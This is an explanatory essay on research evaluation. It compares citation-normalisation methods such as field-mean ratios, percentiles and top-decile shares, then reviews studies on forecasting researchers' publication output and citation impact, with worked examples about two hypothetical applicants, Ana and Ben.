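A panel that has adjusted each paper for field and year still has to combine the papers into a score for the researcher. The oldest common method divides each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, then averages these ratios. A score of 1 means the papers are cited, on average, as much as others from their fields and years. Database companies sell versions of this score under names such as "field-weighted citation impact". *Quantifying lifetime productivity changes* (Kwiek and Szymula, 2025) uses one that counts citations in the year of publication and the next three years. Other methods average the papers' citation percentiles or report the share of a researcher's papers that are in the top 10% by citations.

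How these scores differ depends on the shape of the citation distribution. In a *lognormal distribution*, the logarithms of the citation counts follow a normal bell curve. Rodríguez-Navarro and Brito (2022) found that the standard deviation of the natural logarithm was always around 1.0 in the topics they examined, which included graphene, cancer and stem cells. The fit by Radicchi and colleagues implies 1.14. If we take 1.07, a value between the two, a paper z standard deviations above the middle of the bell curve has e^(1.07z) times the median number of citations. The top 10% begins at z = 1.28, or 3.9 times the median. The mean is about 1.8 times the median, from e^(1.07²/2).

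| Position in the field | Multiple of the median | Multiple of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Median paper | 1 | 0.56 |
| Field mean (70th percentile) | 1.8 | 1 |
| Start of the top 10% | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| Start of the top 1% | 12 | 6.8 |
| Start of the top 0.1% | 27 | 15.4 |

A paper with the average number of citations therefore has more citations than 70% of the papers in its field. If a researcher's papers all score 0.8 on the ratio, each is above the median, even though the record may look below average. Real collections can be even more skewed. In *Eleven Years of BRACIS*, the median was 2 citations, the top 10% began at 14 (7 times the median), and the top 1% began at 47 (23.5 times the median). The mean was between the 75th and 80th percentiles. The lognormal multiples are only a rough guide to that conference's papers, because they have few citations and differ in age by up to a decade.

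Suppose Ana and Ben work in a field where citations per paper follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 10 and a mean of 17.7, and the top decile begins at 39. This example ignores the different ages of their papers for now.

| | Ratio to field mean | Average percentile | Share in top decile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.07 | 36 | 10% |
| Ben | 0.62 | 51 | 0% |

Ana's paper with 130 citations, her only one in the top decile, reverses the order, as it did between their mean and median citations.

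The average percentile is robust because no single paper can add much to it. If Ana's biggest paper had 1,300 citations instead of 130, her ratio would go from 1.07 to 7.7, but her average percentile would rise by less than a tenth of a point. This helps keep one freak result or database error from misleading a panel. But the papers that matter most to someone looking for a breakthrough also add little to the score. In this field, a median paper needs 3 more citations to gain 10 percentile points, while a paper at the 99th percentile needs about 150 more to gain 0.9 points and reach the 99.9th.

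Some bibliometricians think nobody should average percentiles, because equal steps in percentile do not correspond to equal steps in citations. In *How large is the error effect when summing or averaging*, Tang (2025) measured how much difference this makes to universities. For each of four fields, Tang took the 1,000 universities with the most articles from 2014 and ranked them by average citations and by average percentile. The rank correlation was 0.94 in physics and 0.86 in engineering. Tang calls the effect relatively small, though Lomonosov Moscow State University moved 159 places in the physics ranking. But Tang counts any departure from average citations as an error, and people use percentiles because they distrust that average. The result shows how far the two scores disagree, but not which is the better guide to a university's research. In an earlier exchange that Tang describes,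 Haunschild and Bornmann asked for a comparison with an outside standard such as peer review, which would be more informative.

The share of top-decile papers is easy to explain and, with fractional counting, comparable across fields by construction. However, it ignores how far each paper is above or below the threshold. Bornmann and Williams point out that a researcher whose highest-ranked paper only reaches the top 11% scores zero, as does one whose highest-ranked paper only reaches the top 71%. A paper that just reaches the top decile also counts as much as the year's most-cited paper. For someone with ten papers, the share can change only in steps of ten percentage points, unless ties at the threshold are counted fractionally.

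### Whether all fields share one citation curve

Dividing a paper's citations by its field's mean works well only if fields differ in their average number of citations but not in how unevenly those citations are spread among papers. Radicchi and colleagues claimed that this is so. They divided each article's citations by the average for its field and year, and found that the distributions for disciplines as different as nuclear physics and developmental biology fell on nearly the same curve. A single lognormal with a variance of 1.3 fitted all of them. By this measure, an aerospace engineering article with 20 citations (3.5 times its field's mean) would be more successful than a developmental biology article with 100 (2.6 times its field's mean).

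They also pooled the articles from their disciplines and checked what share of each discipline's articles reached the top 20%. In a fair ranking, each share should be about 20%. The shares had a standard deviation of 12.4 percentage points when they ranked by raw citations and 1.15 when they used the rescaled counts. Chance alone would produce 1.09. In *Universality of Performance Indicators based on Citation and Reference Counts*, Evans, Hopkins and Kaube (2011) found the same variance, about 1.3, for reasonably well-cited papers from one institute and from a preprint archive.

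Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011) found less support for the claim when they tested it on far more fields in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*. They used articles from 1999 in 184 fields, each with at least 1,000 articles, and counted ten years of citations. Across all fields combined, an article needed about 2.36 times its field's mean citations to be in the top 10%. If citations relative to the field mean had the same distribution in every field, about 10% of the articles in each field would be above that threshold, and chance would put about 13 fields outside the range from 9% to 11%. They found 55 fields outside it. Crystallography had 7.0% of its articles above the threshold, while the materials science of paper and wood had 14.0%. These differences mostly persisted over time, since a field's share in 1999 correlated at 0.69 with its share in 1994.

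Uncited papers explain much of the disagreement. Radicchi and colleagues had left them out and thought it made no difference. When Waltman and colleagues left them out too, only 23 of 176 fields were outside the range, compared with 14 expected by chance. Those fields were concentrated in engineering, materials science and the social sciences, where average citations are low. In petroleum engineering, the mean after ten years was 1.65 citations, so an article with five citations scores 3.

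Waltman and colleagues nevertheless defend the ratio because some fields may really have a few highly influential papers and many unimportant ones. They argue that a method that forces every field into the same distribution of scores would take credit away from the influential papers. Percentiles do this, since exactly 10% of each field's papers are in its top decile whatever they achieved. Citation data can't show whether the uneven spread is a quirk of citation habits or a real difference in influence. A panel that believes the first should use percentiles, and one that believes the second has a reason to prefer the ratio. *A field- and time-normalized Bayesian approach to measuring the impact* (2024) cites a comparison by Dunaiski and Visser in which percentiles were less biased by field and year than scores based on the mean.

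The ratio is also a problem when comparing papers of very different ages. *Universality of citation distributions and its explanation* (2020) followed 40,195 physics papers from 1984. When citation counts were divided by their mean, the distributions for the first six years fell on one curve, but those for years 7 to 25 diverged, especially among the most-cited papers. A ratio of 10 is therefore not equally rare for a three-year-old paper and a twenty-year-old one.

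### What top-decile counts reveal about breakthroughs

Top-decile papers are common enough to count, and evaluators have long assumed that they indicate who will produce the much rarer papers that change a field. Rodríguez-Navarro and Brito regard the top 0.01%, or one paper in 10,000, as a suitable level for these rare papers, and they express the assumption mathematically. If a share s of an institution's papers is in the world's top 10%, then about s² should be in the top 1%, s³ in the top 0.1% and s⁴ in the top 0.01%. An institution that matches the world average has s = 0.1, so the formula correctly gives one paper in 10,000 for the top 0.01%.

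The rule turns small differences in s, the share of papers in the top decile, into very large differences in the expected number of papers in the top 0.01%. It also fails when an institution contains different kinds of group. In one example, two groups publish 500 papers each. One has 20% of its papers in the top decile, and the other, which works on incremental improvements, has none. Calculated separately, the expected number of papers in the top 0.01% is 500 × 0.2⁴ = 0.8 for the first group and zero for the second. Pooling the papers first gives an s of 0.1 and an expected number of 1,000 × 0.1⁴ = 0.1, one-eighth of the separate total. In real data for 200 US universities in the physical sciences and engineering, separate calculations added up to 146 expected papers in the top 0.01%, while pooling gave 89.

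They developed the argument to explain why Japan frequently wins Nobel Prizes even though, for many years, less than 1% of its papers reached the world's top 1%. In their account, a large volume of incremental technological research hides the groups working at the frontier. This is plausible, but prizes lag behind discoveries, so part of the mismatch may reflect Japan's past strength.

In graphene research, the EU's lead over the US in total papers did not extend to the most highly cited papers. Rodríguez-Navarro (2026), in *Improving disruptive research in the EU*, compared graphene papers from 2016 to 2020 whose authors all worked in the EU with those whose authors all worked in the US. The EU had 9,049 papers and the US 5,802, and the EU had more at every level up to about 30 citations. But the US had 125 papers in the world's top 1%, compared with the EU's 27, and nine papers with 502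 to 794 citations, compared with the EU's one. His earlier paper, *The Rn-index* (2024), reports that common indicators fail at the breakthrough level in approximately 50% of cases.

These comparisons concern countries and institutions, and the method suits individuals even less. *Probability and expected frequency of breakthroughs* (2018), an early defence of the method, set a strict condition that it not be used at low levels of aggregation. At the individual level, one paper can change the estimate greatly. If one researcher has one top-decile paper in ten and another has two, their values of s are 0.1 and 0.2. The method raises s to the fourth power, so the second researcher's estimated chance of producing a one-in-10,000 paper is 16 times as high, because of a single extra paper that may have passed the threshold by one citation.

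### Choosing the field

All of these scores depend on what counts as the field. Waltman and van Eck give an example from their own subject, information science. Its papers have far fewer citations than papers in the life sciences, so it seems fair to compare them only with each other. The same reasoning applies within information science, where papers on the measurement of science get more citations than papers on libraries, and within the measurement of science, where papers on citation analysis get more than papers on co-authorship. Correcting for every such difference would eventually leave nothing to compare. They conclude that there is no objective place to stop, and that the choice should depend on the purpose of the comparison.

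The choice of field classification matters more for small units than for large ones. Waltman and van Eck calculated the share of top-decile papers for faculties and research groups at one European university using two classifications. One was the roughly 250 subject categories of the Web of Science, which sort journals into fields, and the other was about 4,000 fields that an algorithm had built from citation links between individual papers. The share differed by more than five percentage points for 14.6% of the 130 research groups, but for none of the 13 faculties. Those groups each had at least 50 papers, so the choice will usually affect a single applicant with ten papers more.

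A broad field label can change a ranking, as Ana and Ben's records show. The median of 10 citations might describe the whole discipline, while in their own specialty the median is 3.5 and the top decile begins at 14. Ben has three papers at or above that level and Ana has two, so Ben now leads on the top-decile measure, where he previously scored zero. Ana still leads on the ratio, because dividing both records by the same field mean can't change their order. If the candidates came from different specialties within the discipline, however, the broad label could reverse that order too, by favouring the specialty whose papers are cited more.

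Sorting papers into fields by journal works poorly for general journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. Databases put these in a "multidisciplinary" category, where a good mathematics paper would be compared with the most-cited papers in biology. Bibliometricians commonly reassign such papers to a field based on their references.

A paper's percentile also depends on which countries the reference set covers. Suppose a country's papers in a field typically get half as many citations as the world's. In a lognormal field like Ana and Ben's, a paper that just reaches the national top decile is only at about the 74th percentile worldwide. *The normalization of citation counts based on classification systems* (2013) points out that database coverage has a similar effect, because adding local journals with few citations raises the percentiles of other papers. If a paper is at the 80th percentile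 among 1,000 papers and the database adds 500 that all have fewer citations, the paper moves to the 87th percentile.

Percentiles are unstable in very small fields. In a reference set of 20 papers, moving one place in the ranking changes a paper's percentile by five points, and the top decile contains two papers. The smallest combination of category and year in Bornmann and Williams's data contained one paper, which would be at the 100th percentile by the "at or below" rule and at zero by the "below" rule. Small categories, several labels per paper and generous treatment of ties can together place more than 10% of papers in the "top 10%". *Tracking High-Impact Researchers Through Highly Cited Tails* (Sajindra and Ó Colgáin, 2026) compares Irish papers only with other Irish papers, and about a quarter of all papers qualify.

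### Papers too recent to rank

If Ana and Ben each published two papers a year from 2022 to 2026, only the four papers each published in 2022 and 2023 have a complete three-year citation window at the end of 2026. Each researcher's six newer papers are the best evidence of their current work, but those papers have the least reliable citation percentiles.

A few citations can move a new paper a long way. If papers of a certain kind average three citations in their first two years, and citations arrive independently, about 87% of those papers will have between one and five. On the scale of the BRACIS conference, one citation puts a paper in the 40s and five put it in the low 70s, so chance alone could make the same paper look mediocre or good. The month of publication also matters, because a paper from January is compared with papers from the following December, which have had almost a year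 less to collect citations.

A new paper's percentile can also fall while its citation count rises, if the rest of its reference set gains citations faster. Papers that are slow to find readers start at a low percentile and climb. To allow for such delays in the graphene comparison, Rodríguez-Navarro counted citations from 2023 to 2025 to papers from 2016 to 2020, but did not consider this choice flawless. Short citation windows also make comparisons between fields less reliable. When Waltman and colleagues shortened the window from ten years to three, the share of top-decile papers varied much more from field to field, while a five-year window was only slightly worse than ten. The three-year window that many evaluators use therefore gives faster but noticeably less accurate results.

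Current software makes it easy to use the same citation window for all papers. *BIP! Ranker* (2026), a free library for large citation databases, can count citations over a fixed number of years from publication and sort papers within each field into the top 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and the rest. This makes papers of different ages comparable, but only once the full window has passed for each. For Ana and Ben, a panel could base the percentiles on the four papers with complete windows and judge the other six by reading them. Because four papers are very few, the panel could also include older papers if their records go back far enough.

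### The paper's percentile and the journal's

New papers have so few citations that panels are tempted to judge them by their journals. A journal's percentile shows where it ranks in its field, usually by the average citations of its papers. *Nonlinear Journal Prestige Normalized Productivity* (2026) uses these percentiles to compare journals across disciplines, just as others use percentiles to compare papers, because the same average may be outstanding in one discipline and ordinary in another. A journal's percentile is available on the day a paper appears, but it is based on other researchers' papers.

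A journal's citation record is a poor substitute for a paper's own percentile because citations vary too much among papers in the same journal. If a journal's median paper has three times as many citations as its field's median paper, and citations are as unevenly spread in the journal as in the field, about 40% of the journal's papers would be in the field's top decile, four times the normal share. But 15% would be below the field's median. Journals also differ in the shape of their citation distributions, not only in their averages. The study of physics papers from 1984 also compared three journals and found that their distributions still differed after citations were divided by the mean.

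A paper's citation percentile sometimes depends partly on its journal's prestige, which readers may not realize. According to *Which percentile-based approach should be preferred for calculating normalized citation impact values?* (2013), the SCImago research group breaks ties between papers with equal citations by placing the one from the more prestigious journal higher. Most recent papers are tied at zero, one or two citations, so this rule would decide much of their ranking.

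Comparing a paper only with others in the same journal is misleading, because an average paper in a demanding journal scores the same as an average paper in a weak one. Waltman and van Eck review an analysis of a British research assessment in which citation scores adjusted by journal hardly correlated with peer reviewers' judgements, while scores adjusted by field correlated significantly. A journal's percentile is most useful as a provisional forecast for a paper that is too new to have a citation record. The panel should replace it with the paper's own percentile once the citation window has closed.

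## Forecasting how much a researcher will publish

A forecast of a researcher's output can start from what happened to earlier researchers with similar records. Kwiek and Szymula provide the largest set of such histories, covering 320,564 scientists from 38 countries who were still publishing in 2023, at least 25 years after their first paper. They divided each career into an early stage (publishing years 5 to 14), a middle stage (years 15 to 24) and a late stage (2019 to 2023). At each stage, they ranked the scientists by productivity within each of 16 disciplines and divided each ranking into deciles.

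One measure of productivity gives each co-author full credit for a paper and weights the paper by its journal's citation percentile, with weights that rise steeply. *Are Scientists Changing their Research Productivity Classes* (Kwiek and Roszka, 2024) applies this type of weighting to Polish scientists, counting a paper in a journal at the 99th percentile 5.5 times as much as one in a journal at the 50th. A scientist can therefore reach a high productivity decile with many papers, with fewer papers in prominent journals, or with a mix of the two.

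The table shows what percentage of the scientists in each decile were in the top decile at the next stage.

| Decile at the earlier stage | Top decile at mid-career (%) | Top decile in late career (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (most productive) | 52.39 | 53.83 |
| 9 | 20.94 | 19.77 |
| 8 | 10.33 | 9.79 |
| 7 | 6.26 | 5.66 |
| 6 | 3.66 | 3.51 |
| 5 | 2.49 | 2.36 |
| 4 | 1.68 | 1.69 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 1.08 |
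| 2 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| 1 (least productive) | 0.51 | 1.36 |

### Turning a backward share into a forecast

Kwiek and Szymula started with the 32,063 scientists in the top decile at mid-career and looked back at their early careers. They found that 16,799 (52.39%) had also been in the top decile early on, while 162 (0.51%) had been in the bottom one. A panel needs to know what share of the early top decile was still there at mid-career. That share is also 52.39%, because each decile is a tenth of the same 320,564 scientists, so the early top decile also has 32,063 members, and the same 16,799 people belong to both groups.

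This works only because the groups are equal in size. If 500 of today's 1,000 most productive scientists came from an early group of 5,000, they would be half of today's top scientists but only a tenth of the early group.

An early-career scientist in the top decile had about a 52% chance of being in the top decile at mid-career, roughly five times the base rate of 10%. A panel that predicted top-decile output for every such scientist would still be wrong almost half the time. Few of the errors would be extreme, since only 82 of the 32,063 scientists who started in the top decile dropped to the bottom one. Scientists who started in the ninth decile reached the top at twice the base rate, and those in the eighth reached it at almost exactly the base rate, even though they had published more than 70% of their peers did.

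Odds ratios make the same pattern look stronger than it is. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For scientists who started in the top decile, the odds were 52.39 / 47.61 = 1.10. Only 5.3% of the others reached it, for odds of 0.056. The odds ratio is therefore nearly 20, although 52% is only about ten times 5.3%. After adjusting for gender, citations, international collaboration and team size, Kwiek and Szymula report odds ratios between 11.7 in immunology and 23.0 in mathematics.

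The 52% applies to people who stayed in research for at least 25 years, so for a young applicant it is the chance of top-decile output if they stay that long. Part of the 52% may come from differences between generations. The rankings combine people who started publishing in the 1970s with people who started in the 1990s, and output per scientist has risen since, particularly when every co-author gets full credit. Those who started later would tend to rank higher at both stages, which would raise the figure just as mixing career ages raises the R² of an h-index forecast.

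The late-career figure of 53.83% is also less reliable because some papers by the youngest scientists in the sample probably count as both mid-career and late-career. The late stage begins in 2019 for everyone, but a scientist whose first paper appeared in 1998 was in mid-career until 2021 or 2022. The early and middle stages don't overlap, so 52.39% is the safer figure to use.

### How class width and period length change the figure

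Other studies have found that 35% to 66% of highly productive scientists stay highly productive. Some of this variation arises because the studies define the top class of scientists differently and follow people over different periods.

| Group | Top class | Periods compared | Stayed in the top class | Multiple of base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists in 38 countries | 10% | Early career and mid-career | 52% | 5.2 |
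| Polish associate professors | 10% | Assistant and associate professorship | 46.5% | 4.7 |
| Italian professors | 10% | 2001–04 and 2005–08 | 55% | 5.5 |
| Italian professors | 10% | 2001–04 and 2009–12 | 41% | 4.1 |
| Polish full professors | 20% | Assistant and associate professorship | 52.6% | 2.6 |
| French physicists | 25% | 1986–91 and 1992–97 | 66% | 2.6 |

The French figure comes from Turner and Mairesse's (2005) study of 497 condensed-matter physicists, as summarised by Kwiek and Roszka. Of the most productive quarter in the first six years, 66% were in the top quarter again in the next six. This isn't directly comparable with the 52% who stayed in the top tenth, because the top quarter is easier to stay in. A physicist who falls from the 99th percentile to the 80th leaves the top tenth but remains in the top quarter.

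The share of scientists who stay in a top group depends partly on how wide the group is. In a simple model where scores follow a bell curve at both stages, with a correlation of 0.76 between them, about 52% of the top tenth stay in the top tenth, 61% of the top fifth in the top fifth, and 65% of the top quarter in the top quarter. So the French physicists and the scientists in 38 countries could have been equally steady, even though one figure is 14 points higher than the other.

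Comparing top groups of different widths can also hide a real difference in how steady researchers are. Kwiek and Roszka (2023), in *Once highly productive, forever highly productive?*, looked back over the careers of 2,326 Polish full professors. About 52.6% of those in the top fifth as assistant professors were still there as associate professors, and 50.8% of those in the top fifth as associate professors were still there as full professors. The 52.6% nearly matches the 52.39% for top deciles, but in the bell-curve model, scientists as steady as those behind the 52.39% figure would have reached 61% for a top fifth, so the Polish professors changed places more.

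The effect of time is clearest in a study of Italian professors, *How long do top scientists maintain their stardom?* (Abramo, D'Angelo and Soldatenkova, 2017). It tracked 2,883 professors who were in the top tenth of their field in 2001–2004 and stayed on a university's staff until 2012. In the next four-year period 55% were in the top tenth again, and in the one after that 41% were. Only 35% were in the top tenth in all three periods. That share was 45% in biology and 20% in civil engineering.

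To score a professor, they divided each paper's citations by the average for cited papers from the same field and year, multiplied the result by the professor's share of the credit, and added up the results for all the papers. A professor could therefore drop out of the top tenth by being cited less, without publishing less, so the Italian figures are an imperfect guide to output alone.

The Italian counts also show how much a second period adds to a forecast. Of the 1,572 professors who were at the top in both of the first two periods, 1,004 (64%) were still there in the third. Of the 1,311 who had dropped out in the second period, 192 (15%) returned in the third. A panel that knew only that someone had been at the top in 2001–2004 would have given both groups a 41% chance of being there in the third.

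If every top professor had a 55% chance of staying at the top from one period to the next, whatever their earlier record, about 30% would have been at the top in all three periods. The actual 35% suggests that some professors were more likely to stay than others. Lasting differences between people could explain this, as could cumulative advantage, in which success brings more success. In *Explorations of Cumulative Advantage Using Data on French Physicists*, Hall and Mairesse (2024) found strong evidence of cumulative advantage.

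Low output also persists. Of 4,703 Italian professors who scored zero in the first period, because they had no papers in the database or none that had been cited, 54% scored zero again in the second. They made up 19% of all the professors who stayed on, so their chance of scoring zero again was nearly three times the base rate.

*Top Research Productivity and its Persistence*, by Veugelers and Kelchtermans, followed biomedical and exact scientists at the Belgian university KU Leuven from 1992 to 2001. About 25% reached the top productivity class at least once, and 5% were persistently in it, or roughly one in five of those who ever reached it. These figures depend heavily on the length of the study, since a longer one gives people more time both to reach the top and to fall from it.

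The Belgian and Italian results for women differ. *Top Research Productivity and Its Persistence* (Kelchtermans and Veugelers, 2013), the published version of the Leuven study, found that women were less likely than men to reach the top for the first time, but found no evidence of a gender bias against reaching it again. In Italy, 28% of the women in the first period's top tenth stayed there throughout, compared with 36% of the men. The Italian comparison doesn't adjust for discipline, and biology and civil engineering differ by 25 points, so it can't show whether women and men in the same field differ.

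The rule for counting papers also matters. For 4,165 Polish associate professors, Kwiek and Roszka calculated what share of the top decile had also been in the top decile as assistant professors. With full credit for every co-author, the share was 46.5% with journal weights and 45.6% without them. When they divided the credit among co-authors, it fell to 40.1% with journal weights and 41.8% without them. Journal weights made little difference, but dividing the credit lowered the share by about four to six percentage points. One possible reason is that people who work in large teams tend to keep doing so, which keeps their full counts high from one stage to the next.

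### A steady rank and an uneven path

A decile is a relative ranking, so the output needed to reach it can change a great deal. In the Polish study, entering the top decile took about 3 journal-weighted papers in four years for an assistant professor and about 16 for an associate professor. Anyone who stayed in the top decile had therefore increased their output several times over, while someone who kept publishing at the old rate would have dropped to about the middle of the ranking.

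Yearly counts also vary by chance. If a researcher's average stays at four papers a year and each paper appears independently of the others, the count will be below two or above six in about one year in five. Over 20 years, this researcher will typically have a best year with eight papers and a worst year with one, and the best year could come at any time. A graph of the counts might therefore appear to show a peak and a decline even though the average never changed. The chance error in a single year's count is about two papers, or half the average. In a five-year average it is 0.9 papers a year, and in a ten-year average it is 0.6.

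Real careers vary for other reasons as well. The two joined lines that Way and colleagues fitted to each computer science professor's output have the equation

papers per year = b + m₁t up to year t\*, and then b + m₁t\* + m₂(t − t\*).

Here t is the number of years since the professor was hired, b is the starting rate, m₁ is the yearly change before the turning point t\*, and m₂ is the yearly change after it. A career matched the accepted story of an early peak and a slow decline if the rate rose at first (m₁ above zero), later fell (m₂ below zero), turned within the first ten years, and fell more gently than it rose. They fitted the model to 1,091 professors with 10 to 25 years in the job, and 20.1% met all four conditions.

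Many yearly records are too noisy to show a turning point, so the other four-fifths of professors didn't necessarily follow a different but definite shape. Once Way and colleagues allowed for the bent line's extra flexibility, a single straight line described the record equally well for two-thirds of the professors. They also tested the effect of moving a few papers into neighbouring years. This seldom changed the result for 77% of the professors, so much of the variety is probably real.

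Professors' output most often peaked in their fifth year on the job, shortly before most US universities decide on tenure, but some published the most in their first year and others in the latest year on record. Other fields show similar variety. *Arbitrariness of bibliometric parameters* sorts the yearly output of 28 senior German pharmacologists and toxicologists into seven different patterns.

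### Before and after tenure

Tenure is a permanent post that US universities grant after a trial period of several years, and researchers who don't get it usually have to leave. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compared the output of 12,611 US faculty in 15 disciplines over the five years before and after they received tenure. On average, output rose steeply and peaked in the year before tenure. This happened at universities of every rank, whether people received tenure 6 or 14 years after their doctorate.

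After tenure, average output fell in business, economics, mathematics, sociology and political science. It stayed near its peak in the other ten disciplines, where researchers mostly work in laboratories with grants and large teams. Most people in these ten fields published more per year after tenure than before, and most people in the other five published less, but in every field some doubled their output and very few stopped publishing.

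These patterns affect which years a forecaster should use. Suppose an economist and a chemist each published 1, 1, 2, 2 and 4 papers in the five years before tenure. A forecast based on the last year's rate is 20 papers over the next five years, and one based on the five-year average is 10. The higher forecast is probably too high for the economist, because output in economics tends to fall from its peak, and the lower one is probably too low for the chemist, because output in chemistry tends to stay near its peak.

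Tripodi and colleagues also found that differences in output between researchers shrank as tenure approached, were smallest in the year before it, and then grew again. A panel comparing candidates in that year can therefore expect their output to differ more later.

Researchers can change topics while publishing at a steady rate. When Tripodi and colleagues counted only papers on topics that researchers had worked on before tenure, output rose and then fell in all 15 disciplines. Papers on new topics kept total output up in the laboratory fields. A department that hires someone to continue a particular line of work can therefore expect fewer papers on it than a forecast of total output implies.

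Tripodi and colleagues checked whether tenure or time since the doctorate might account for the break. Graduates of similar doctoral programmes who went to Europe or to US government laboratories showed smooth changes in output. This comparison can't prove that tenure caused the break, because people who enter the US tenure system may differ in other ways, but it suggests that a forecast for someone in a European post shouldn't be based on the US pattern. The sample also leaves out everyone who was denied tenure, so the figures after tenure describe only those who received it.

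### Making the forecast

The forecaster should start with the researcher's average rate over several years, which is two papers a year for both Ana and Ben. Chance affects a five-year average much less than it affects the latest year's count. When ten years of papers are available, the forecaster can compare the two halves to see whether the rate has changed. The forecaster should count past and future papers by the same rule.

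The next step is to find earlier researchers in the same field who were at the same career stage and had similar records. For Ana and Ben, these could be people who had been publishing for about five years at the end of 2021 and had 8 to 12 papers from 2017 to 2021. The forecaster then counts the papers each person published from 2022 to 2026, including people who published none. If the job is a US tenure-track post, people who started such posts at the end of 2021 are a better guide, because output in those posts usually rises until the tenure decision.

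The peers should also come from roughly the same years. Among the Polish associate professors in the top decile in 2018–2021, the median rank as assistant professors was at the 97th percentile for those under 40 and at the 42nd for those aged 55 or over. The older group had only 26 people, but the gap probably has less to do with late bloomers than with ranking people who had been assistant professors decades ago against people who held that post recently, when Polish scientists published much more.

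The peers' later output gives both a central forecast and a range. Suppose there are 200 peers, and they later published a median of 9 papers, with a tenth publishing fewer than 4 and a tenth more than 16. The forecast for Ana is then about 9 papers from 2027 to 2031, with an 80% chance of between 4 and 16. If each co-author gets full credit for a paper, the forecast for Ben is the same, so the panel has no reason to prefer either of them on expected output.

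## Forecasting how much new work will be cited

Ana and Ben are each expected to publish about nine papers, so the panel now has to forecast how often other authors will cite them. An obvious method is to multiply the number of papers a researcher will probably write by the citations each will probably get. Hönekopp and Khan (2012) found support for a similar method in *Future publication success in science is better predicted by traditional measures*. They used the earlier records of 85 oncology researchers to predict their publication success after 2000. The best predictor combined past productivity with the past citation rate of the researcher's average paper. Its R² was about 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.52 for the rate at which the h-index had grown.

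Rates of past achievement also predicted better than cumulative totals. Suppose two oncologists have 40 papers each, one after 10 years of publishing and the other after 20. The first has been publishing twice as fast, and that pace is a better guide to the next ten years than the total. Mazloumian's best single predictor was also a rate, the number of citations a scientist was currently receiving per year.

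Hirsch, however, found that citations per paper was the weakest predictor among his physicists. Both results could be right, because the average may help only when the forecaster also knows how much the person publishes. Someone with two famous papers and nothing else has a very high average but may write little in future. The choice of predictor decides how Ana and Ben rank. They are equally productive, but Ana averages 19 citations per paper against Ben's 11, so combining productivity with the average favours her. The h-index rate favours Ben, whose h-index has grown by 1.6 points a year against her 1.

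An R² of 0.60 would cut the typical error by 37%, but with 85 people, the 95% confidence interval for R² runs from about 0.47 to 0.73. The best of several predictors in a small sample also usually does worse on new people. "Publication success" combines how much people published with how often others cited them, so some of the 0.60 probably comes from how steadily people publish. Citations to a researcher's next paper are likely to be harder to predict than an R² of 0.60 would imply.

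### Highly cited papers in Ireland

A much larger study, published in October 2026, follows researchers in Ireland from one year's papers to the next. Sajindra and Ó Colgáin took papers from 2022 to 2025 from Scopus, left out reviews and books, and kept the roughly 10,000 a year whose first or corresponding author had an Irish address. Scopus assigns each journal to one or more of about 330 subfields, and each paper belongs to all of its journal's subfields. For each subfield and year, they marked the most-cited tenth of the Irish papers.

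A paper's score is the share of its journal's subfields in which it reaches the top tenth. A paper that reaches the top tenth in three of four subfields scores 0.75. Every Irish co-author gets the full score, so six Irish co-authors of that paper would receive 4.5 points in total. A researcher's score for the year is the sum over that year's papers only, so no paper counts in both the record and the outcome.

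The table groups researchers by their 2022 score. For each later year, it gives the median score of those who were still active, meaning those who published at least one paper with an Irish address that year.

| Score in 2022 | Researchers | Median in 2023 | Median in 2024 | Median in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 4 | 29 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Above 3, up to 4 | 33 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Above 2, up to 3 | 110 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
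| Above 1, up to 2 | 388 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Exactly 1 | 1,999 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 29 highest scorers in 2022 had a median score of 5 that year. Their median fell by more than half in 2023 but was still higher than any other group's, which shows both persistence and regression to the mean. The regression also appears when looking back in time. The 26 researchers who scored above 4 in 2025 had a median of about 2.1 in 2022, 2.7 in 2023 and 3.3 in 2024. Much of the first group's decline and the second group's rise comes from choosing people in their best year.

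Regression to the mean alone should make the median drop once and then level off, so the further drop from 2 to 1 might be a real decline. But the 38 researchers who scored above 4 in 2023 had a median of 3 in both of the next two years, and these groups are too small to show whether the decline is real.

Sajindra and Ó Colgáin go too far in concluding that a single highly cited paper has little predictive value. They base this on researchers who scored exactly 1 in 2022 and had a median score of zero afterwards. That median means only that fewer than half of them scored above zero, and in 2023, 37% of the active ones did. Whether 37% is high or low depends on how often researchers who scored zero in 2022 scored above zero in 2023, and the study has no such comparison group.

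Several years of data distinguish between researchers better than a single year does. Among active researchers who scored in at least one year from 2022 to 2024, 36% scored again in 2025, compared with 48% of those who scored in at least two of those years and 66% of those who scored in all three. These groups overlap because researchers who scored in all three years are also counted in the other two groups.

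| Years with a score, 2022–2024 | Researchers | Active in 2025 | Scored in 2025 | Share of active | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 7,046 | 3,225 | 950 | 29% | 13% |
| Two | 1,520 | 1,196 | 500 | 42% | 33% |
| Three | 430 | 393 | 260 | 66% | 60% |

The last column matters because a forecaster can't know in advance who will still be active. More than half of the researchers with one scoring year published nothing from an Irish address in 2025. Some will have moved abroad and kept publishing, so 13% underestimates the share who wrote a highly cited paper anywhere, but 29% leaves out everyone who gave up research.

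### What could produce the persistence

If every researcher had the same chance of scoring each year, the shares of active researchers in the table would be about equal. They differ a great deal, so there is some lasting difference between these researchers, but it may be how much they publish rather than how good their papers are or how often each paper is cited. Sajindra and Ó Colgáin estimate that about a quarter of the papers score. (The true share is probably lower, because the estimate counts a paper twice if it reaches the top tenth in two subfields.) If every paper had the same 25% chance, someone who wrote one paper a year would score in 25% of years, and someone who wrote four would score in 68%. Differences in output alone could therefore produce a gap as wide as the one between 29% and 66%. Testing whether some researchers' papers are consistently better cited would require comparing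 people who publish equally often.

The sharing rule adds to the problem. If the same six people write one highly cited paper together every year, all six look persistent, although the data contain only one successful team. Among researchers who scored above 3, about a third were neither first nor corresponding author on any of their scoring papers. A panel that hires one member of such a team can't assume that this person's later work will be cited as often as the team's.

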